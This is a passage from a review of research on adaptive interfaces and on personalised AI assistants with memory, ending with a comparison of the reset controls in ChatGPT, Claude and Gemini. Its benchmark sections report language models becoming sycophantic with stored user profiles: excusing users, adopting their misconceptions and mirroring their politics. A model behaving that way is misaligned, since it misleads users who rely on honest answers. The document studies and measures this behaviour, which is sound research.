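In *An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software*, McGrenere, Baecker and Booth (2002) tested an alternative to Office's menus in people's own workplaces. Their version of Word had a full interface and a personal one, and users could switch between them with one click. The personal interface started with only six functions, and users added any others they wanted. Twenty people who already used Word 2000 worked with this version for four weeks, then went back to the ordinary program with its adaptive menus.

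Of the 19 people with complete usage logs, 14 spent at least half of their word-processing time in the personal interface. Thirteen of the 20 ranked this version above Word 2000, both with and without adaptive menus. Six of the other seven used the personal interface at first but gave up on it because they found that setting it up took too long.

Seven of the 20 participants didn't know that Word's short menus had been adapting to them until the researchers told them in the final interviews. Six of those seven were among the ten people the researchers had classed as "feature-shy" because they disliked having many functions on the screen. Only two of the ten feature-shy people ranked the adaptive menus above the plain full ones, compared with seven of the other ten. McGrenere and colleagues suggest that people like an adaptive program less when they don't know it is adapting. This is plausible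 and would count against hidden adaptation in general, but groups of ten are too small to establish it. A dislike of crowded menus could also explain why someone both failed to explore them and ranked them low.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Everyone used the versions in the same order. The personal interface also had far fewer functions than Word's, so its popularity might have come from its simplicity rather than from who controlled it.

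Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, removed this problem by giving all three menus the same split design. In the static menu, the top four items never changed. In the adaptive menu, the program filled those four places with recently and frequently used items and could replace one after any selection. In the adaptable menu, the places were empty until the user filled them. Twenty-seven students made the same 200 selections twice with each menu, and could customise the adaptable menu between rounds. The selections, with command names disguised, came from the logs of an administrative assistant who used Word every day.

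In the second round, the 200 selections took an average of 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The static menu was significantly faster than the adaptive menu whichever order people tried them in. But it had an unfair advantage because the researchers chose its top items knowing exactly which selections were coming, which no designer could know for a real user. The 22 students who customised their menus properly did as well without this foreknowledge, averaging 301 seconds with the adaptable menu and 302 with the static one.

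Of the five students who didn't customise properly, four had been given the adaptable menu first. They had not yet seen a menu with useful items at the top, so they had no reason to think arranging one was worth the trouble. Findlater and McGrenere conclude that an easy mechanism isn't enough and that people may also need an example. The same could be true of a reset, because people who have never seen an assistant answer without their profile have little idea what removing it would change.

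Customising also took an average of 142 seconds. The adaptable menu saved about 13 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive one, so users would need some 2,200 selections to recover that time. The assistant whose logs the researchers used made 200 of these selections in roughly four weeks, and at that rate recovering the time would take about ten months. Compared with a plain menu that nobody had arranged, the adaptable menu saved about 80 seconds per 200 selections, enough to recover the time within two months. So time savings alone can't justify choosing user control over good automatic adaptation.

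Most of the students still preferred to have control, with fifteen choosing the adaptable menu, eight the adaptive one and four the static one. Sixteen also thought the adaptable menu was the most efficient, although the measurements did not support this. Findlater and McGrenere could not explain the mismatch. It is a reason for caution about any study that asks people whether personalisation helps them, because their answers may partly reflect how much control they feel they have.

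### When suggestions are often wrong

An adaptive interface depends on guesses about what the user wants. Tsandilas and schraefel (2004), in *Usable Adaptive Hypermedia Systems*, pointed out that the evidence behind these guesses is often poor, so even an advanced learning algorithm may get a user's goals wrong. Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, measured how wrong guesses affect users by simulating a prediction system and fixing its accuracy in advance.

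Twelve people looked for a named country in a randomly ordered list of 50 names. The program highlighted four or eight names as suggestions, which included the right one 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. In half the conditions, the program also shrank all the other names. Finding five countries took 11.7 seconds on average at 100% accuracy, 21.3 seconds at 80% and 29.1 seconds at 60%.

Most of that slowdown is unsurprising, since people had to search the whole list whenever the right name wasn't highlighted. But the errors also made the correct suggestions less useful. Finding a highlighted name took 2.3 seconds when every suggestion was correct and 2.7 seconds at 60% accuracy, excluding searches that lasted more than eight seconds. In those long searches, people had usually overlooked the highlighted name and gone through the entire list. This happened 78 times in 1,728 at 60% accuracy, 36 times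 at 80% and never at 100%.

People also misjudged how reliable the program was. At 60% accuracy, nine of the twelve believed that it failed more often than it succeeded. Shrinking the other names made people slightly faster than plain highlighting did when every suggestion was right, but slowed them more as accuracy fell, because the name they needed might be tiny.

Every condition included suggestions, so the experiment can't show directly that 60% accuracy was better than no help. Tsandilas and schraefel think it was, because even with the slower design, a search at 60% accuracy took 6.3 seconds on average, while finding a name that the highlighting had missed took 8.7 seconds.

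### Copying a button or moving it

By this point the results looked contradictory. Split menus had helped in 1994 and hurt in 2004. Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006), in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, set out to find which features of a design made the difference. They built three adaptive versions of Word's toolbars and compared them with the ordinary one:

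- The split interface copied useful commands to an extra toolbar and left the originals where they were.
- The moving interface took useful commands out of drop-down panels and put them on the main toolbar, which shifted the neighbouring buttons sideways and closed the gap in the panel.
- The visual popout interface left everything in place and highlighted useful commands in magenta.

In theory, the moving interface should have saved the most work, because it promoted only commands that were hard to reach, while the extra toolbar also held copies of buttons that were already one click away.

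In the first experiment, 26 experienced Office users completed flowcharts, colour-coded quotations in a table and edited a poster about a country, once with each interface. The tasks required so much thinking that the completion times were almost useless for comparing the interfaces, but the ratings were more informative. People rated the split interface significantly higher than the ordinary toolbars and the magenta highlighting, and ranked it highest of the four. Several liked being able to ignore the extra toolbar. With the moving interface, some people found it convenient that a promoted button appeared near its old position, while others were disoriented when buttons vanished from the panels.

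The second experiment replaced realistic work with quick, repetitive clicking to make differences in speed easier to detect. Eight researchers saw a picture of a button and had to find and click it, 52 times per trial. The adaptation promoted the right button either 30% or 70% of the time. People were significantly faster with the split interface than with the ordinary toolbars (*p* = 0.003). The improvement with the moving interface fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.073). When the extra toolbar held a copy of the right button, people used that copy 93% of the time at 70% accuracy and 81% of the time at 30% accuracy.

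This is decent evidence that copying works, but weaker evidence that copying beats moving. The two designs did not differ significantly in speed, and only eight people took part. A later review, *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009), cites the 2006 study as showing that copying is both faster and preferred. The rankings give some support for the preference, but the data don't establish that copying is faster.

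In 1994, Sears and Shneiderman considered copying items to the top section while leaving duplicates further down, but decided against it. Their experiment suggested that people scan the top section whatever they are looking for, so the duplicates seemed pointless. They may have been right about search time, but they did not account for people who have learned a layout and need a reliable place to look when the prediction is wrong.

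### Accuracy against predictability

The 1997 debate between Shneiderman and Maes left open whether designers should choose a simple rule that users understand, such as showing the last eight commands they used, or a learning algorithm that guesses better but that users can't follow. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied the two qualities separately to test how much each matters.

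Twenty-three experienced Office users clicked 60 target buttons in each of four conditions, again with a modified version of Word. An adaptive toolbar in the top right corner held copies of eight buttons. The researchers put it far from the originals so that people had to look away to check it. In two predictable conditions the toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons, and in two unpredictable ones its contents changed at random. The researchers fixed the sequences in advance so that, under each rule, the toolbar contained the target 50% of the time in one condition and 70% in the other.

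They had three hypotheses. Higher accuracy would improve speed, use of the toolbar and satisfaction. Higher predictability would improve the same three things. And predictability would affect satisfaction and use more than accuracy would. The averages were as follows, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Predictable, 50% accurate | Predictable, 70% accurate |
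|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task time in seconds | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the target | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Useful | 3.36 | 4.77 | 3.73 | 4.77 |
| Frustrating | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| In control | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| Predictable | 2.41 | 3.00 | 3.82 | 4.43 |

The hypothesis about accuracy was right. Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% cut the task time by about a tenth, and people used the toolbar more and found it more useful and less frustrating. The hypothesis about predictability was only partly right, since predictability raised satisfaction but had no significant effect on speed or use. The expectation that predictability would matter more than accuracy was wrong. When Gajos and colleagues compared the random toolbar at 70% accuracy with the predictable one at 50%, people were 23 seconds faster with the random one, used it more, and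 rated it more useful, more efficient and less frustrating. The predictable toolbar did better only on predictability.

Predictability raised people's sense of control by a full point on average, about as much as accuracy did, and helped them know when the toolbar would have what they needed. Eye-tracking also suggests that people used the predictable rule to skip some useless glances, though only 16 participants were tracked. They looked at the toolbar in vain 34% of the time under that rule and 41% under the random one, while someone who looked every time would have failed 40% of the time. Gajos and colleagues conclude that a gain in accuracy can't fully make up for a loss of predictability, or the reverse.

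The result contradicts Shneiderman less than it seems to, because all the unpredictability was confined to one toolbar that people could ignore, and every original button stayed in its place. In the 1989 experiment, the whole menu kept moving. A random toolbar that is right 70% of the time is also artificial. The researchers used randomness to stand in for the most inscrutable algorithm possible and set its accuracy by hand. They showed that 20 extra percentage points of accuracy can be worth more than an understandable rule, but not that a real learning algorithm would achieve that gain.

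Participants often said the random toolbar seemed to behave randomly, yet many assumed it was trying to guess what they wanted or to help. So people will surely also attribute intentions to an AI assistant that writes fluently about their own lives.

### When adaptation helps

Across these experiments, adaptation tends to help when it is accurate, adds to a stable layout, and leaves the old route working. Horvitz's threshold for acting without asking, *c*/(*b* + *c*), gives a simple reason, where *b* is the time a correct guess saves and *c* is the time a wrong one wastes. Suppose, using invented timings, that a correct guess on a separate toolbar saves one second and a wrong one wastes a 0.3-second glance. The threshold is then 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. If a wrong guess moves a familiar button and the user needs 1.5 seconds to find it again, the threshold rises to 60%. This difference could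 explain why the split toolbar helped even though its predictions were wrong much of the time. It also suggests that the Office team overgeneralised in concluding that imperfect automatic customisation is usually worse than none.

How often an interface changes also matters. Gajos and colleagues think this explains why studies of split menus conflict. Sears and Shneiderman rearranged each menu once, so people could learn the new layout, whereas Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menu could change after every selection.

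The telephone directory of 1985 doesn't fit the pattern, because it restructured itself drastically and still helped. Gajos and colleagues suggest that users had little familiarity to lose, since the directory had over a thousand entries, too many for anyone to have learned where they were. Its users were also new to it. This explanation came after the experiment, and no single experiment has varied accuracy, stability, pace and the user's experience together. The pattern is a reasonable reading of several small studies, and the evidence is strongest for accuracy.

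Accurate adaptation also has a drawback. Findlater and Gajos report that highly accurate adaptive menus made people efficient but less aware of the features they weren't using, and that people then did worse on new tasks. Less accurate menus had the opposite effect. The loss of breadth with accurate menus is the one Jameson warned about.

### From toolbars to written answers

A personalised chatbot resembles the self-reordering menu more than the split toolbar, because the profile can affect any part of an answer and no unadapted version appears next to it. Users can still get unadapted answers from an unpersonalised chat, but they have to leave the conversation to do so. People ignored between 7% and 19% of the helpful copies in the 2006 experiment, and Findlater and Gajos suspect that the distance of the extra toolbar was partly responsible. If so, a button under each answer that shows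 the reply without the profile would probably get more use than a mode that people have to find in a menu, though none of these experiments tested that.

An assistant could separate the adapted part from the stable part in another way when it writes prose. It could first give a general answer to the teacher's question about leaving a job, then add a marked paragraph on what changes because of the mortgage and the child. The teacher could skip that paragraph or disagree with it. This would work less well for a profile's influence on tone or emphasis, which isn't confined to one paragraph.

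The harm from inaccurate suggestions probably carries over to AI assistants too, since it depended on people's trust in the suggestions and not on anything special about lists. A user who catches an assistant bringing up something irrelevant may start to discount memories that would have helped. But the percentages don't carry over, because accuracy in these experiments meant how often the suggestions included the one correct button or country, and career advice, for example, has no single right answer.

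Users would also find an assistant's accuracy much harder to judge. Participants in the 2008 experiment had the target on the screen, so they could see immediately whether the toolbar contained it. Their average estimates of the two accuracy levels, 50% and 69%, were almost exactly right. A wrong suggestion also did little damage, because participants knew what they were looking for and kept looking until they found it. Someone asking an assistant for advice has no such target to check the reply against.

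The studies were also short. In the 2008 experiment, people spent between two and a half and five minutes with each version of the toolbar, and even the workplace studies lasted only weeks. A profile can build up for years, and over that time a user might learn to anticipate its effects, as Lieberman hoped, or might forget what the answers were like without it. Studies this short can't show which is more likely.

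The biggest difference is in what satisfaction means. People liked the accurate toolbar because it saved them time, so their ratings reflected how well it served them. A toolbar can please its user only by offering the right button, but an assistant can also please people by agreeing with them, and a profile gives it more to agree with. If the teacher reports being happier with personalised advice, the advice may be better informed or just closer to what the teacher wanted to hear.

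## Experiments comparing language models with and without memory of the user

Researchers can test what a profile does to written answers, which toolbar experiments can't show, by giving the same model the same question with the profile, [*M* ‖ *q*], and without it, [*q*], and comparing the answers. This is in effect a reset, repeated far more times than the teacher could manage alone. The researchers only leave the profile out of the prompt, as an unpersonalised chat does, so they do not test whether a deleted profile stays deleted in a real product.

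Most of these studies test for two faults, sycophancy and cross-domain leakage. Sycophancy here means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring users more than the facts warrant. Cross-domain leakage occurs when a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about something unrelated.

### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked the researchers' chatbot whatever they would normally ask such a program. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous chat. The students averaged about 90 queries each.

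The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's readers had decided that they had. The researchers rewrote the posts as questions that any student might ask, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?", and put them to five models under four conditions:

- no context
- synthetic context, made of unrelated machine-written conversations and matched in length to a student's own chat
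- a student's real conversation
- a memory profile extracted from that conversation

Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. It labeled an answer sycophantic only if the answer did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 answers, its labels matched those of the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with real conversation | Change with memory profile |
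|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are in percentage points and come from a regression that adjusted for the scenario, the student's gender and politics, and how accurate the model's picture of the student's personality was. Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in under a third of its answers without a profile and in roughly three quarters with one.

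It is less clear that the profile's contents caused this. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Models also did not become significantly more sycophantic towards students whose personalities they had described more accurately. The study did not test an empty profile with the same instruction, which would have separated the two explanations. If the instruction is the main cause, a company could fix much of the problem by rewording it, and a user who deleted half the profile would gain little.

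The synthetic conversations contained nothing about the students, yet they were associated with increases of 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. So a long chat can make some models more agreeable whatever it is about. Users can address this by starting a fresh chat, but not by resetting the profile. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because that model produced gibberish with many of the long contexts and the researchers excluded those cases.

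GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, shows that a profile doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic. But the researchers built their profiles with a simple method, because companies don't offer their own memory features through the interface for programmers. Results could be better or worse for ChatGPT or Gemini as people use them.

### Mirroring political views

Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant political explanations towards the user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each described a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each text matched their views. This part of the study did not use memory profiles.

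Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average, but it did have an effect when the model could work out the student's politics. The students had scored each model's guess at their views from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy went with a rise in the match between the explanation and the student's views of 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. With a very accurate guess, the explanation was therefore closer to the student's views than with no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

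These shifts are small, but they are clear cases of hidden adaptation, since the question did not mention the student's politics. Students also didn't have to talk about politics at length for the shifts to occur. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude's for 45%.

The students gave different ratings to the two explanations in 48% of pairs. These differences can't all be attributed to the conversation, because two explanations written without any context would sometimes have received different ratings too, and nobody rated such pairs.

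### Questions chosen to make models fail

PersistBench found the most alarming failure rates, with medians of 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions about leakage and 200 about sycophancy, each with its own set of stored memories.

The researchers found the questions behind these rates by searching for ones that made models fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a few memories and paired them with a question. Three models answered, and a judge model scored how badly they failed. A search program then generated variations on the pairs that had caused the worst failures. The researchers tested the best of these on three more models and removed pairs that only caused failures in the first three. For leakage, this step cut 875 candidates to 251, and human reviewers then removed those that seemed unnatural or didn't test what they were meant to.

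The rates therefore measure how often models fail on questions selected because models fail them. They don't mean that half of an assistant's ordinary answers contain stray memories. In a check on five models, the second round of selection alone raised the leakage rate by about 15 percentage points. It raised the sycophancy rate by only about 3 points, because the models were already failing on 80% to 100% of those questions. Pulipaka and colleagues consider the sycophancy questions close to what users would meet in practice. But the search had already favoured failures before that check, so the sycophancy rates are probably too high as well.

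The scoring method also raises the failure rates. Each model answered every question three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure on that question. If each answer is scored separately, the median failure rates fall to 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy. The table gives the single-answer rates for five of the models, along with the share of questions on which each model failed to make full use of a memory it needed.

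| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 76% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 69.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 95.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 99% | 5% |

GPT-5.2's sycophantic answers were concentrated on particular questions. If they had been spread evenly, the chance of at least one in three attempts at a question would have been 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%, but the observed rate was 59%. Someone who repeats one of the affected questions in the same personalised setting may well get the same sycophantic answer again.

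Two control experiments tested how much the memories contributed to sycophancy. When the researchers removed the memories, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy questions on average. Some of these failures may not be real, because the judge could still see the memories and may have mistaken a chance match with them for agreement with the user. In the other experiment, the researchers paired each question with the memories from a different question. The sycophancy failure rate then fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%.

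This second result is strong evidence that the content of a memory matters, which seems to conflict with what Jain and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of questions. The Reddit quarrels had no particular connection to the students' profiles, while PersistBench searched for memories that would distort the answer to one specific question. A profile may therefore make a model a little too agreeable in general and much too agreeable on subjects where the profile records the user's opinion.

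### Deciding what to leave out

Leakage is often more irritating than dangerous. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), another test of personalised assistants, gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial cosmetic surgery. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that add unrequested mental health advice to a correct factual answer, or turn a neutral question into a personal advice session. Such answers can be accurate and still reveal to the user, or anyone reading over their shoulder, that the assistant has stored information about them.

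In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured such faults with 1,700 questions. They tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems, and scored the answers for irrelevant use of memories, sycophancy and repetition. To score repetition, they converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged the similarity between answers to related questions, and subtracted that average from 1. For example, if a user's profile mentions hiking, a model would get a low score if it answered questions about presents, weekends and books by talking about hiking each time.

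Every memory system lowered the overall score, by between 26.2% and 61.1%. Simple retrieval of old passages lowered it less than systems that summarise the user. Part of this drop follows from the test's design, because a model without memory can't mention a hobby it has no record of. The results on false factual claims are more informative, since a model can accept those with or without a profile. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting them was 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it.

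Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved stored facts even when the question was unrelated to them. The models then gave each word of the memories more than twice as much attention, on average, as each word of the question. Attention is the weight a model gives to different parts of its context as it writes. The researchers tried five existing remedies, which either prompt the model to check whether a memory is relevant or condense the memories first. With GPT-4o-mini, the more effective remedies improved the score by up to 20%, but lowered the score on a separate test of recalling facts about the user by up to 8.5%. The milder remedies preserved recall and improved the score by at most 6.7%. No remedy brought the score close to the one achieved without memory.

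In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) kept the profile and asked models to decide what to do with it. Their test, RPEval, pairs a question with a stored preference that the model should ignore, take into account, or let determine the answer. For example, a model should ignore a user's liking for music with a strong rhythm when the user asks for something to fall asleep to. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, while the four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though the prompt included an instruction to judge whether the preference applied.

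Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but their data only partly support this. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (12% against 28%), but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, did worst.

Their proposed fix, RP-Reasoner, works backwards from the wording of the question. It lists several things that the user might want, and imagines how the user would have phrased a request for each. It then favours the intentions *i* that best explain the actual question *q*, given the memories *m*:

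*P*(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *i*, *m*) · *P*(*i* | *m*)

The first factor on the right is how likely the user is to phrase the request this way if they want *i*, and the second is how likely they are to want *i* in the first place. If the teacher had wanted to discuss a habit of giving up, they would more naturally have asked "Am I giving up again?" than "What should I consider?" The method would therefore tend to leave *m*₆ out of the answer.

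On RPEval questions with several stored preferences, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for the best alternative prompt, but most of its answers still misused at least one preference. Feng and colleagues also report that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80% of failures taken from a commercial assistant. Only part of that 80% is due to the method, because a plain prompt already handled 55% of the individual preferences in that set correctly, and RP-Reasoner raised this to 83%.

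### When the correction disappears

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built MIST, a test for cases where a user states a misconception, the assistant corrects it, and the product then saves a note of what the user believes. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and morals, they simulated an earlier conversation in which a user argued for a wrong answer. They then asked the question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it.

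Their measure of sycophancy considers only the questions that a model answers correctly without context, and gives the share on which it switches to the user's wrong answer. GPT-5.2 produced these results:

| What the model received | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, morals | Accuracy, morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 1.3% | 1.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% | 89.7% |
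| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% | 78.6% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% | 55.7% |

The moral questions had two possible answers, so the accuracy with Mem0 was barely better than guessing. All five models in the study became more sycophantic with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate on the moral questions was 1.6% with the whole conversation and 40.2% with Mem0's notes.

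The full conversation did much less harm than notes drawn from it, so Bensal and colleagues blame the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's claim and discard the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the results were almost the same whether the assistant had supported or criticised the misconception. But when the simulated user accepted the correction, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Users who have changed their minds can therefore help by telling the assistant before they leave the chat.

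These conditions are unfavourable for memory. Mem0 supplied between one and two notes per moral question on average, and the simulated conversation had been about the same question. A real profile contains much other information, which might dilute the effect.

Bensal and colleagues tried three fixes, all with Mem0 and GPT-5.2. They checked each one on a separate recall test, on which unmodified Mem0 scored 73.6%.

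| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, morals | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extraction from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The last two fixes reduced sycophancy without reducing recall, which is good evidence that memory doesn't have to cause this much sycophancy. Neither is ready for a product, though. To make Mem0 read the assistant's messages, the researchers labelled them as the user's, so the system recorded the assistant's corrections as though the user held both views. With the summaries, nothing reconciled new information with old, so contradictions would probably build up over time.

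The success of the summaries also makes it harder to offer an editable profile, because separate notes are easier to delete but can lose the context that made a statement harmless, such as the assistant's disagreement with it.

### What memory adds

The same experiments can measure the benefits of memory. PersistBench includes 100 questions for which the model needs at least one stored fact, and usually several. The median failure rate on these questions was only 16.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 used all the relevant memories in 98% of its answers. Reviewers had to confirm that the memories were useful for these questions, so the result shows that good models can use a profile well when a question calls for one, but not how often ordinary questions do.

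Models do much worse on such questions without the profile. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), all four models scored below 3% on 1,000 questions about users when they had no access to the earlier conversations. This is expected, since a model can't know a stranger's preferences, but it shows what a user gives up by resetting. The difference was less extreme in *FinPerMA* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions about users' finances. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored about 17% without memory, 45.4% with Mem0 and 53.4% with the full history.

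In FinPerMA, scores also fell after an event that should have changed what the system recorded about the user. The score with Mem0 dropped to 38.9%, while the score with the full history fell only to 51.9%. Even an outdated profile was much better than none on these questions, which were written to require a profile.

*ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* (The Decoder, 2026) reports how ChatGPT's memory scored on OpenAI's tests of recalling facts about the user, following preferences, and staying current as time passes. Recall rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% in an earlier version to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

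These are big improvements, and they matter to users who have had to keep repeating facts about themselves. But the three tests compare one memory system with another, not with an assistant that has no memory. They also reward correct use of the profile without measuring how often the model uses it where it doesn't belong or becomes too agreeable because of it. PersistBench suggests that a model that uses relevant memories well doesn't necessarily avoid these problems, and vice versa. Gemini 3 Pro was among the best models at using relevant memories and among the worst for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 was the least likely to use memories where they didn't belong, but it missed or only partly used the relevant facts in nearly a quarter of cases.

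### Would better memory make a reset unnecessary?

Most of these experiments used models that their makers have since replaced. Some of the faults may now be smaller, but newer results suggest that they have not disappeared. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) added a note recording a common misconception to factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. Researchers were still treating sycophancy caused by memory as an unsolved problem in October, when *Memadapter* (2026) proposed another method to counter it.

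Developers have made progress, as shown by GPT 5.1's steadiness in the study by Jain and colleagues and GPT-5.2's low leakage. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether better filtering could fix the remaining problems. They added a memory to the prompt only if its meaning was close enough to the question's, and gradually raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. The filter reduced the harm by removing almost all the memory, as a reset does.

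Using another model to choose the memories was a milder intervention. It cut leakage from 50% to 31% but hardly affected sycophancy, and failures to use needed memories rose from 19% to 27%. A carefully optimised prompt gave a better balance than always using memories or avoiding them by default. It instructed the model to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's opinions as facts. Future models may well do this sorting without a special prompt.

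Even perfect sorting by relevance can admit a false memory. The judgement that the teacher gives up when things become difficult would, if true, matter a great deal to a question about leaving a job, so a relevance filter might let it through. RP-Reasoner would keep it out only because of how the teacher happened to phrase the question. In MIST, accurate notes corrected up to 87% of a model's wrong moral answers, so the mechanism that spreads a user's mistakes also spreads their good information. Models can check a claim about the Great Wall of China against what they learned in training. The teacher is better placed to check a claim about their own character, because the model has nothing comparable to check it against.

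This is an argument for letting users correct the profile, and a full reset is only the bluntest way to do that. Deleting single notes has its own risks. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes a set of test memories in which one note says that "she" has started weekly therapy, and only earlier notes make clear that "she" is the user's girlfriend. If the user deleted those earlier notes, a model might conclude that the user was in therapy. Users who can't tell which notes depend on others have a good reason to clear them all.

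For a single doubtful answer, though, an unpersonalised chat is enough, and the user keeps the benefits of the profile in other chats. Deletion helps only if the assistant stops using what the user has removed. *PersonaMem-v3* now tests for this, which is sensible because a model can't be relied on to ignore deleted information that the product still puts in its prompt.

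## What the reset controls in current assistants remove and what they leave

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users delete a profile, but they differ in how much they delete, and some keep material they can use to rebuild it. The table compares personal accounts in late 2026, based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Gemini has no single button for clearing the profile, so the steps are taken from *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026).

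| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On unless the user opts out | On | On in Canada, for example; based on consent in the EU and UK |
| What the user can see | A summary that may omit details, or the older list of saved memories | A list of topics that the user can open | A summary sorted into categories, on eligible accounts |
| Deleting one item | Delete it from the summary or list, and from every chat, file or app that contains it | Edit or delete the topic | Edit the summary, delete the chats that contain the item, and disconnect any app that does |
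| Pause | Switch memory off | "Pause memory" | Switch Memory off |
| Full reset | "Delete and turn off memory", then delete the old chats | "Reset memory" | Switch Memory off, delete the chats, and switch off Keep Activity |
| Unpersonalised chat | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Incognito chat, which still follows the user's preferences | Temporary chat, or an ordinary chat with Personal Intelligence off |
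| Turning memory back on | ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats | After a pause, the old memories return; after a reset, Claude starts from scratch | Gemini can again use any chats still in the account |

Google's Keep Activity setting saves chats to the user's account and is on by default for adults. Personal Intelligence is Google's name for personalisation based on past chats, standing instructions and connected apps such as Gmail.

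The defaults are less certain than the rest of the table. The ChatGPT entry is based on OpenAI's 2025 announcement, which mentions users who had "opted out" of memory. For Gemini, Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* confirms the default only for Canada. Where memory is on by default, people get a profile without deciding to have one and may not know there is anything to reset.

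### What the memory pages show

Users who want to reset a profile will probably want to read it first and check afterwards that it's gone. ChatGPT's memory summary isn't reliable enough for either. OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources the product doesn't display individually. So the teacher from the earlier example might not see in the summary the judgement that they give up when things get difficult, even though ChatGPT can still use it.

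OpenAI says its reset control, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes the remembered information "shown in the summary". The control may well also delete remembered information that the summary doesn't show, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

ChatGPT also lists sources under some answers, such as a past chat or an email that contributed to the personalisation. Users can open a source, delete it, or mark it as irrelevant, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor that shaped the answer. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, which described an earlier version of Gemini's memory, warned that the label for answers based on saved information might occasionally be wrong.

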